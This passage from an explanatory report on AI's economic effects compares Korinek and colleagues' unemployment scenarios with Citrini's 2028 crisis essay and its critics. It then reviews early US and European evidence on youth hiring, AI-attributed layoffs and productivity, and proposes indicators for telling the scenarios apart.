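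In normal times, 0.63 percent of office workers quit each month. The substantial scenario reduces office employment by 3.9 percent by 2030, so firms could make this cut by leaving about six months' worth of vacancies unfilled. Unemployment still rises, because people who quit find fewer office jobs open. The extreme scenario reduces office employment by 21.5 percent, almost all of it after 2027, which is too fast for quits to cover. People also quit less when jobs are scarce, so firms have to lay off even more workers.

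Unemployed office workers also look for jobs in other occupations, where they are at a disadvantage. The model represents this disadvantage with a number between 0 and 1. At 0.17, a hundred unemployed office workers compete for other jobs as if they were 17 people from those occupations. Korinek and colleagues calculated this value from US survey data for 2010 to 2019, when about one in seven unemployed people who found a job moved between office work and other work. The modest scenario keeps 0.17, while the substantial scenario uses 0.08 and the extreme scenario uses 0.04.

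Some evidence supports the middle value. Among unemployed sales and clerical workers who find a job, 28 percent find it outside office work, compared with 10 percent of managers and professionals. Using the rate for managers and professionals alone would give a value of about 0.09. The value of 0.04 is a guess about what happens when a large part of the office workforce is searching at once. The extreme scenario partly offsets the 0.04 value by assuming that other employers recruit faster. Each month they advertise half of the extra jobs they want to fill, compared with a tenth in the modest scenario.

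| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search outside office work counts as | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Office employment since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among office workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

These figures imply that other occupations absorb about seven of every ten lost office jobs in the substantial scenario, but fewer than four of every ten in the extreme one. For comparison, the annual US unemployment rate peaked just below 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

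The results also depend heavily on wage rigidity. The next table varies it in the extreme scenario.

| Wage rigidity | Time for half the gap in pay to close | Office wages compared with no AI | Unemployment among office workers | Unemployment among all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 year | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| 0.75 | 2.4 years | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
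| 0.9 | About 7 years | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

Evidence from people who stay in their jobs suggests a wage rigidity near 0.9, because employers rarely cut anyone's pay. New employees' pay is much more flexible. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5 partly because pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, and they expect a large, visible shock to have the same effect. If employers freeze pay rather than cut it, nearly a quarter of office workers would be unemployed in the extreme scenario. The choice matters much less in the substantial scenario, where even a rigidity of 0.9 raises office unemployment only to 5.4 percent.

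Unemployment lowers GDP surprisingly little in this model. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 37 percent above the no-AI path if pay adjusts at once, and still 29 percent above it if pay adjusts most slowly. The only loss is the work the unemployed would have done, because firms can sell everything they produce, however many of their customers are out of work. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model therefore can't produce a loop in which layoffs reduce spending and lower spending causes more layoffs. It also leaves out business cycles and financial crises.

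### Citrini's 2028 scenario

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini, 2026) describes that loop. James Van Geelen, founder of the investment research firm Citrini, wrote the essay with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah and published it on February 22, 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, and they present it as a scenario, not a forecast.

In the story, AI agents become good enough at office work for companies to cut staff and spend part of the savings on more AI. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, which reduces its total costs by 14 percent. The people it laid off spend less, and those who still have jobs save more in case they are next. Businesses that sell to consumers lose revenue, so they automate more work to protect their profit margins, which puts more people out of work. Citrini describes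 this as a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

Office workers do much of the consumer spending, so their job losses weaken demand. According to Citrini, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending. In its scenario, office workers who lose their jobs draw on savings, which hides the problem for two or three quarters, but the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. Many of these workers take worse jobs. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 to driving for Uber for $45,000. This influx of workers pushes down pay for people already doing those jobs.

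The trouble then spreads to finance. Software companies default on loans from private credit funds, which lend to businesses outside the banking system. The losses reach life insurers that had invested people's retirement savings in those loans. Homeowners with excellent credit records start to miss mortgage payments because they borrowed against salaries they no longer earn. By June 2028 the unemployment rate is 10.2 percent (Lichtenberg, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, 2026), and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its 2026 high (Invezz, *Citrini research*, 2026). The essay uses the term "ghost GDP" for output that enriches only the owners of computing power and never reaches ordinary consumers (IBTimes UK, *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*).

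The day after publication, the Dow Jones index, then near 50,000, fell 821 points, or less than 2 percent, and IBM's shares fell nearly 13 percent. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, attributes the falls to the essay. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggests that the week's dip may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Investors had other reasons to sell. New US tariffs of 10 percent took effect that week, as Brady (2026) reports, and Greenberg lists worries about private credit, geopolitics and speculation. Software shares had also been falling before the essay appeared, and Citrini itself wrote about that sell-off on February 11. The fall in share prices is evidence that the essay frightened investors, but very little evidence that its scenario will happen.

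It is useful to put Citrini's story next to the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, because the two agree on a lot.

| | Extreme scenario, start of 2030 | Citrini, June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| Labour share | Falls from 60% to 45% | Falls from 56% to 46% |
| Output | Grows by 15% a year | Recession from 2027 |
| Pay outside office work | A third higher than without AI | Falls |
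| Can weak spending reduce output? | No, by assumption | Yes, and this drives the story |

Unemployment and the labour share are similar in both. Whether the economy booms or shrinks depends almost entirely on what happens to spending.

### Where the workers' lost income goes

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, replied two days after the essay was published. Its central objection is that output can't surge while total demand collapses. In national accounting, everything an economy produces is bought by someone, whether for consumption, investment, government use or export, and unsold stock counts as investment by the firm that holds it. If AI raises output, at least one of these kinds of spending must therefore rise too.

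Suppose a company replaces an employee who costs $100,000 a year with AI that costs $20,000. The $20,000 becomes income for the AI company, its staff and its suppliers. The other $80,000 goes to the employer's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. The income hasn't disappeared, but some of it has moved from a person who would have spent most of it to people who may save more.

Citadel Securities' accounting objection is correct and rules out ghost GDP in the literal sense. Citrini's essay is inconsistent on this point. It describes real GDP falling in 2027, but later says the output is still there and just no longer passes through households. Firms soon stop producing output that nobody buys.

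But the same accounting identity holds in every recession, when output falls until it matches what people are willing to spend. AI could raise the amount the economy can produce while weak spending lowers the amount it actually produces, so the identity doesn't rule out the recession Citrini describes. How likely that recession is depends on how much spending would be lost and what could replace it.

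Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn and owners of capital spend 40 cents. In Citrini's scenario, $10 of every $100 of GDP moves from workers to owners, so consumption falls by about $5. Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion a year in early 2026, or 2 percent of GDP. To fill the gap, it would have to rise to about 7 percent. In Citrini's scenario, the largest data-centre companies still spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year. Investment therefore hardly rises, and under these assumptions demand would fall short.

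In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the economy would instead have too much demand, with shortages and high interest rates. 15 of every 100 dollars move to owners, which would reduce consumption by 7.5 dollars. But firms also need extra capital worth almost two years of GDP, most of it within about three years, and that investment would be many times larger than the fall in consumption.

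The danger of weak demand is greatest if AI can replace a lot of people using little new equipment. Citadel Securities doubts that it can, arguing that replacing office workers on a large scale would take vastly more computing power than the world now uses. This seems right for the next few years, given how scarce chips are. But a country can lose demand even while investment booms, because much of the money spent on American data centres pays for chips made in Asia, and Taiwan and South Korea do very well in Citrini's scenario.

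Citrini's estimate of how much consumers would cut back also looks high. In the essay, a 2 percent fall in office employment reduces discretionary spending, or spending on non-essentials, by 3 to 4 percent, and office workers account for about 75 percent of that spending. If 2 percent of them stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent. At least half of the decline must therefore come from unusually high spenders losing their jobs or from people who still have jobs becoming cautious. Fear of losing a job makes people save, but its effect on spending is much harder to predict than the direct effect of layoffs.

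Citadel Securities also cites John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would shorten the working week to 15 hours. Instead, people wanted more and better things. This is a good reason to doubt that the economy will run out of things to sell, but Citrini worries that people won't have the money to buy what they want.

### Whether falling sales lead to more automation

This step of the spiral is plausible because a company that is losing customers has a strong reason to cut costs. But the company also has less work to do (a shop with half as many customers gets roughly half as many complaints to answer), so it needs less AI as well as fewer people.

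Lower pay also counteracts the spiral. In the extreme scenario, a 55 percent pay cut would make people as cheap as AI. But in Citrini's example, a $200-a-month AI agent does the work of the product manager who earned $180,000 a year. Her pay would have to fall by almost 99 percent to match the agent's cost, so no realistic pay cut would save her job.

The price of AI is therefore crucial, and it might not stay at $200. If every company tried to replace its office staff at once, they would bid up the price of chips. Citadel Securities calls this a natural boundary, since firms stop replacing people once computing costs more than employing them. But the boundary moves as chips and algorithms improve, so it is more likely to slow automation than to stop it.

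If competition makes firms pass on their savings through lower prices, everyone whose income holds up can buy more. But debts don't shrink along with prices. If a household's monthly income drops from $10,000 to $6,000 while prices fall by 10 percent, a $3,000 mortgage payment rises from 30 to 50 percent of its income. The $3,000 left after the payment buys less than half of what the $7,000 left before the drop did.

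### How much the credit losses could add

The first wave of credit losses in Citrini's essay is too small to cause a crisis by itself. Private credit totals about $2.5 trillion in the essay, and the large fund managers put their exposure to software at 7 to 13 percent. If software loans made up 13 percent of the whole market and lost 42 percent of their value, as the largest such loan does in the essay, lenders would lose about $137 billion, or roughly 0.4 percent of US GDP.

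The damage would have to come from how lenders responded. In the essay, regulators make life insurers hold more capital against these loans, so the insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a market with few buyers. Nobody can tell who will bear the losses, because the insurers have passed much of the risk to affiliated companies offshore. A small loss could plausibly become a large one this way, but only if several things went wrong together.

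Mortgages are a much bigger threat because Americans owe about $13 trillion on them. Citrini rightly points out that lenders might miss the danger because the loans would be good when made and fail only after borrowers' careers collapsed, whereas many of the loans behind the 2008 crisis were bad from the start. But in the essay, missed payments are still well below 2008 levels in June 2028. Its fictional narrators fear a mortgage crisis later that year, so the crisis can't explain much of the 38 percent fall in shares except through that fear.

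### When governments and central banks could fail to stop it

Central banks usually respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates, which makes it cheaper to borrow for a house or a factory. Citrini argues that rate cuts could repair the financial damage but wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because they don't make human workers worth hiring again.

This confuses jobs lost to AI with jobs lost because people spend less. Cutting rates won't give the product manager her old job back or turn her into an electrician, but it can encourage other people to spend more when she spends less, which protects the jobs of the builders and waiters she used to pay. The spiral depends on this second kind of job loss. Finviz reports a similar reply from the economist MacDonell, who pointed out that the Federal Reserve still had room to cut rates and that the US economy was short of supply rather than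 demand.

Rate cuts could still fail. They have little effect when rates are already near zero, or when households are so deep in debt that they won't borrow at any rate. They are also risky when prices are rising. Citadel Securities expects data centre construction to be inflationary in the near term, and a central bank facing both expensive electricity and high unemployment among office workers might be reluctant to cut. Extra spending also does little for people who can't do the jobs it creates. In the extreme scenario, employers outside office work are already short of staff, so more demand would mostly raise the pay of workers such as electricians rather than help unemployed accountants find jobs.

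Governments can send those people money. Citrini objects that the US government depends on taxing wages, so its revenue falls just when more people need support. In the scenario, federal revenue is 12 percent below projections. Since that revenue is about a sixth of GDP, the shortfall is around 2 percent of GDP, which is small compared with the 15 percent deficits that the essay cites from the COVID-19 pandemic. Citrini also accepts that the United States can't run out of its own currency. The obstacle is political, because legislators in the story consider a tax on AI computing and a public share in AI profits but act too slowly as the economy worsens.

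Citadel Securities thinks democracies would act before things got that bad. It argues that AI could cause a sustained fall in demand only if adoption sped up, AI replaced nearly all labour, governments did nothing, investment absorbed almost none of the profits, and computing power could grow without limit. These conditions are very unlikely to occur together. But an ordinary recession would require only that spending fall for a few quarters faster than investment, rate cuts and government payments could replace it. A recession that begins with office layoffs is therefore quite plausible, but a spiral lasting years would require governments to keep failing after the problem was obvious.

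Neither side calculated how large the fall in demand would be. Daly mentions in *The Convergence Problem* that Mike Konczal put the argument about who receives the income into a formal model of the whole economy. Such a model is a better way to settle the question than a story or an accounting identity.

### Who sells the AI

Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago and a former governor of India's central bank, thinks Citrini is too pessimistic about speed. He points out that automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept working until the 1980s. In *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, a March 2026 column for Chicago Booth, he argues that the outcome also depends on whether the companies that supply AI have market power, which Citrini's loop leaves open.

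In his first case, a few AI companies are far enough ahead of the rest to charge high prices. In the second, many companies sell similar models and competition keeps prices low. If the employee costs $100,000 and the AI costs $20,000 to provide, an AI company could charge almost $100,000 in the first case, while competition would push the price toward $20,000 in the second.

| | Suppliers have market power | Suppliers compete |
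|---|---|---|
| Price of the AI | $95,000 | $20,000 |
| AI supplier's profit | $75,000 | $0 |
| Saving for the firm that uses it | $5,000 | $80,000 |
| Employee's job | Lost | Lost |

The employee loses the job whether or not AI suppliers compete. If they do, the firm can use its $80,000 saving to cut prices and expand, which creates work elsewhere, and lower prices make unemployed people's savings last longer. If one supplier can charge $95,000, the firm has almost nothing to pass on. Former office workers then crowd into gardening, waiting tables and shop work, where they push wages down, while nearly all the gain goes to the AI companies' staff and shareholders. Demand then depends on how much of the extra $75,000 the staff and shareholders spend or invest.

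The Anthropic Institute's model assumes perfect competition, so it doesn't cover the first case. In that case, the large pay rises the model predicts for people outside office work would be much smaller. Rajan thinks the second case is more likely on current trends. He adds that governments could encourage it by regulating AI prices, or by refusing to protect AI companies from competitors that copy their models.

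If competition fails, governments could tax the AI companies and compensate people who lose their jobs. Rajan warns that both are difficult, because it is hard to tell which profits come from market power and whether someone lost a job because of AI, a bad year or poor work. Paying generous unemployment benefits to everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, avoids the second problem. But employers would then have to offer higher wages to fill the many jobs that still need people, so they would create fewer jobs. This objection is strongest when vacancies are plentiful. In a slump like Citrini's, spending from these benefits would also keep other people employed.

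Rajan also asks how AI companies would repay their large and growing debts if one of them became a near-monopoly and governments then cut into its profits. Competition makes this problem worse, because suppliers that earn no profit can't repay much. So competition, the better case for workers, could be worse for the lenders who financed the data centres. If those lenders stopped lending, AI investment would fall, and that investment is the spending most likely to make up for lost wages.

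By August 2026 Rajan was proposing a tax on AI tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for use. Business Today's *'AI Jobocalypse': Raghuram Rajan proposes AI token tax to curb job losses* (2026) reports that he wants to combine it with tax credits for companies that retrain and keep their staff. Like a monopoly, the tax would make AI more expensive, but the government would receive the money. It would save jobs mainly where AI is only slightly cheaper than a person. If AI costs $20,000 and an employee costs $100,000, even a tax that doubled the price of AI would leave the employee out of work. The credits for keeping staff matter because the tax would also fall on workers who use AI to do their own jobs faster.

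## What employment and productivity data show so far

The mass unemployment in these scenarios had not appeared in US national statistics by December 2026. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4 percent for November, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month. The clearest sign of trouble is that people in their early twenties are finding it harder to get hired in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

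### Young workers in exposed occupations

Most studies score each occupation on its exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Accountants and software developers score high, while carpenters and cleaners score low.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three grew by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. With data to July 2025, the gap was 15 percent.

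Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 percent, because less exposed occupations took on more people, so the 19 percent figure doesn't mean that 19 percent of young people lost their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and even in the most exposed group, employment across all ages grew by about 4 percent.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers in both exposed and unexposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose a job. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, and doesn't appear where they mostly use it as an assistant. Base pay has hardly diverged, which fits Korinek and colleagues' assumption that office pay falls slowly when firms need fewer people. But base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

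The size of the gap is uncertain because ADP's clients aren't typical of the economy. The sample includes few firms with under ten employees and too many workers in exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth by about 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, which is within the margin of error. The ADP data show a gap of 13 points over the same period.

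Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, looked at unemployment instead. They measured exposure by what people use Claude for at work, and compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent whose tasks barely appear in Claude's usage data. The difference in unemployment between the two groups hardly changed after ChatGPT came out. However, 22-to-25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that is barely statistically significant. The unemployment comparison could easily miss young people's difficulty finding work, because many people looking for a first job have no previous occupation for the survey to record. Some of them may have gone back to university or taken other work.

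Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, work around the missing occupations by comparing all recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group in the summer of 2026. The result held when Fairlie and Wu also counted people who said they wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. But recent graduates include nurses and teachers as well as programmers, so the average could hide higher unemployment in a few occupations.

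In the broadest study, the Budget Lab at Yale tracked the mix of occupations across the whole workforce for 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the result as broad stability, and Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, from June 2026, reports much the same. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so the mix of occupations could stay stable even if many of them couldn't start their careers.

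### Interest rates, degrees and remote work

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make companies more cautious about hiring, which hurts people who don't yet have a job more than people who do. A gap that opened in 2023 could therefore have little to do with AI.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis tried to separate the effect of the general slowdown from that of AI. According to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*, they found that the shortage of job openings raised unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds by 2.9 percentage points between April 2023 and late 2025, while employers' shift towards AI skills raised it by 1.1 points. To measure that shift, the economists counted job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults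 out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds* notes that such advertisements don't show whether a firm uses AI to replace anyone, so the 1.1-point figure is not an estimate of the effect of automation.

Interest rates explain weak hiring overall better than they explain the gap between jobs that are exposed to AI and jobs that aren't. Construction jobs are among the most sensitive to interest rates and the least exposed to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stays at about 18 percentage points. Their sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much rates affect office jobs. But the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

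Education is a more serious rival explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case AI has little to do with the difference. Alternatively, AI may be best at what universities teach, and the adjustment then removes part of AI's own effect. These explanations are hard to separate in the data because no more than 35 percent of workers have degrees in any of the least exposed fifth of occupations.

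The pandemic also distorts the starting point. Young people's employment in exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to unexposed jobs up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. The choice of dates can even reverse the result for workers of all ages. Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) compares 2017–19 with 2023–26 and estimates that employment grew by about 9 percent in the most exposed occupations and shrank by about 3 percent in the least exposed.

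Remote work could matter because beginners are harder to train when they are never in the office. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that in jobs that can be done from home, unemployment rose by one percentage point among young people and fell slightly among older workers. These are often the same jobs that AI can do. A study by Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. In the ADP data, however, adjusting for remote work only reduces the difference from 18 to 15 points. The two studies use different data, and neither establishes a cause.

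### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

If AI is reducing jobs for young people, the decline should be largest in firms that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, programming and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how these had changed for chatbot users and for similar workers who didn't use chatbots.

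In Denmark, the average effect of chatbots on pay and hours was close to zero by December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, and the results rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Denmark has the same decline in young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations as the United States. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, even at those that also paid for special versions and training. Most users said they had put the time they saved into other tasks.

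France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms. An OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, published on December 1, 2026, found that 11 percent of firms that use AI had cut staff over the past year, compared with 12 percent of those that don't. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 39 percent of the surveyed AI users had expanded.

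These comparisons are the best reason to doubt that AI caused most of the decline in youth hiring, but they could miss some of its effects. If an agency that uses AI takes customers from one that doesn't, the jobs are lost at the second agency. A firm may also stop hiring juniors before it has bought any AI, because it expects AI to do their work in two years. Growing firms may be quicker to adopt new technology, which would hide some of the harm. The Danish data also end before AI agents could do hours of work on their own.

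### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Such counts depend on what employers choose to say. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK. These swings probably reflect a few large announcements and changes in the reasons companies give, rather than equally sharp changes in how many people AI replaced.

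Critics call it "AI-washing" when a company blames AI for job cuts it made for other reasons, as Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) notes. A company with falling sales, or one that hired too many people during the pandemic, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. In other cases, AI may be one of several reasons. Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026) gives the example of the payments company Block, which announced in February that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, and described the cuts as a restructuring around AI.

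Employers reported a smaller effect when the OECD asked them. Among AI-using firms that had cut staff, only 9 percent said AI played a major part, and another 24 percent called it a minor factor. The 9 percent amounts to about 1 percent of all firms that use AI. But layoff counts leave out the people firms never hired, who account for the gap in the ADP data.

Goldman Sachs also estimates job losses without relying on employers' explanations. Its model put the combined drag on employment in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month in June, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs* (2026). A full year at that rate would amount to 132,000 jobs, or less than 0.1 percent of US employment. The bank finds much larger effects in some occupations, with employment in US call centres 39 percent below its earlier trend. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026)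 reports that a Goldman Sachs report in August described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but that by late October the bank was also seeing them in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

The AI boom also creates jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that employment in the parts of construction that serve data centres has risen 319,000 above its usual trend since 2022. This gain isn't directly comparable with the 208,000 layoffs, because the two figures cover different periods and measure different things. The building work also ends when the data centres are finished.

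### How many firms use AI, and what they get from it

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in December 2026. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60 percent. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI use in any business function, so part of the increase over earlier figures comes from the new wording.

Yotzov and colleagues (2026) found that about nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. They could have missed a small gain, since few executives would notice if AI had made their company half a percent more productive. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, often because companies don't train their staff to use the tools. He expects this to change as cheaper, more specialised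 agents arrive.

### Growth, productivity and data centres

The national figures don't show a clear gain from AI either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a growth rate near the bottom of its range over the past two years. GDP grew much faster, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent (about 1.1 percent over the three months).

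Some of this growth comes from building data centres, which adds to GDP even if nobody uses the AI inside them. According to Goldman Sachs figures reported by UA.News, US investment in AI equipment is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1 percent of GDP. Spread over about four years, that is roughly half a percentage point of growth a year. The equipment's actual contribution is smaller because imports don't count towards US GDP. If half the equipment were imported, it would be about a quarter of a point. Buildings and power connections add to this, and the contribution in a strong quarter can be well above the average. According to an Axios report on the 4.3 percent figure, the government had revised its estimate upward because of consumer spending and business investment driven by the AI build-out.

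A gain from using AI would show up in TFP instead, but the formula used by Korinek and colleagues implies that by mid-2026 AI had raised TFP by only 0.3 or 0.4 percent in total. Even if the whole gain had come within two years, it would have added at most 0.2 percentage points a year, far too little to distinguish from ordinary changes in productivity growth.

Workers' share of income has fallen, as the scenarios predict. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employee pay was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (all incomes earned in producing GDP) in the third quarter, so 2026 could become the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. This figure isn't comparable with the 60 percent that Korinek and colleagues start from, or with the 53 percent that Axios reported for the second quarter, because definitions of the labour share treat self-employment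 income and other kinds of income differently. The share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT, so the new low is weak evidence of an effect from AI.

### Why small effects now could still become large

A modest technology would produce small effects, but so could the first year or two of a much larger change. The three paths of Korinek and colleagues start from the same point in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. The table shows the path to 2029, calculated with their formulas.

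| Date | Work done with AI: modest | Substantial | Extreme | Gain in TFP: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17.0% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 7.1% |

At the start of 2027, productivity is only about half a percent higher on the extreme path than on the modest one, a difference too small for statisticians to detect reliably. But over the following year, AI adds 1.9 percentage points to TFP growth on the extreme path, compared with 0.1 points on the modest one.

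The late divergence results partly from the model's assumption that AI spreads along an S-shaped curve from a common starting point. The model therefore shows that a boom in the late 2020s is compatible with data that show little change so far, but it gives no reason to expect one. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, similarly told the Harvard Gazette that the effects on jobs so far have very little power to predict those in five, ten or 15 years, though he expects significant job losses over the coming decades.

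Job losses could also lag behind the technology because of the business cycle. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If that holds for AI, employment figures from a year of strong growth understate how many workers firms could already do without.

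The lack of large changes in the data is evidence against the fastest scenarios. In Citrini's scenario, unemployment passes 10 percent by June 2028, so it would have to rise by more than six points in 19 months. Unemployment could rise that fast in a severe recession, but the figures for late 2026 show no sign that such a rise has begun.

### What would tell the scenarios apart

Anton Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves and spreads, and how much it raises productivity. Several measurements would help answer these questions, and the models give thresholds for some of them.

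| Measurement | Latest reading | Reading that would point to large effects |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work done with AI | About 1.4% in mid-2026 | About 4% (substantial) or 7.5% (extreme) by the start of 2028 |
| TFP growth during 2027 | About 1% a year is normal | About 1.5% (substantial) or 2.9% (extreme) |
| Unemployment in exposed jobs compared with unexposed ones | No clear change | A relative rise of 1 percentage point or more |
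| Office employment | Still growing slowly in the most exposed jobs | A fall of more than about 0.6% a month, too fast for normal quits to cover |
| Pay outside office work | Advertised pay has risen more slowly than in exposed jobs | Pay rises faster than in office work |
| Rise in AI research productivity per point on Epoch AI's index | About 9% | More than 15% |

The share of work done with AI is the most useful of these, but it is also among the hardest to measure. Official surveys count the firms that use AI, so they don't register the change when a firm goes from using it on 2 percent of its work to 20 percent. AI companies' usage data come closer to measuring this share, but each company's data cover only its own customers.

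The unemployment test is better at detecting a disaster than a moderate change. Anthropic's economists think the smallest difference their method could detect is 1 point, so a doubling of unemployment in the most exposed jobs from 3 to 6 percent would be obvious. But in the substantial scenario, unemployment among office workers rises by only 1.6 points by 2030. The test would also miss Citrini's spiral if waiters and builders lost their jobs as fast as accountants, because it measures only the difference between groups. To give faster warning, *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI-related job loss through unemployment benefit claims. A rise in layoffs of experienced office workers would be more worrying than the present shortage of entry-level jobs.

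Pay could help distinguish an AI boom from an ordinary recession. Office workers lose jobs in both, but only the boom makes electricians and builders scarce enough for their pay to surge. So far, advertised pay has risen faster in the jobs most exposed to AI, which is the opposite of the boom pattern. It rose by about 46 percent in those jobs between 2021 and 2026, compared with 25 percent in the least exposed, according to Business Today. Part of that difference comes from employers seeking more senior people, which is consistent with weak hiring of beginners.

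AI companies could cross Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 percent per point while national employment and productivity still looked normal. Detecting this would require data on how much each new model speeds up research and how the companies divide spending between staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues have asked the companies to publish both.

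## How forecasters test the scenarios, and what they expect

Researchers can't yet tell the scenarios apart using economic data, so they have looked for other tests. They have asked experts what would happen if AI progressed at a given speed, graded predictions whose dates have passed, and checked whether bond prices are consistent with explosive growth. In the surveys, even experts who assume very rapid AI progress expect far less growth than models of explosive growth predict.

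### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished it, and only two respondents came from the group of especially well-known economists.

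Respondents first gave the odds that AI at the end of 2030 would best match each of three descriptions:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
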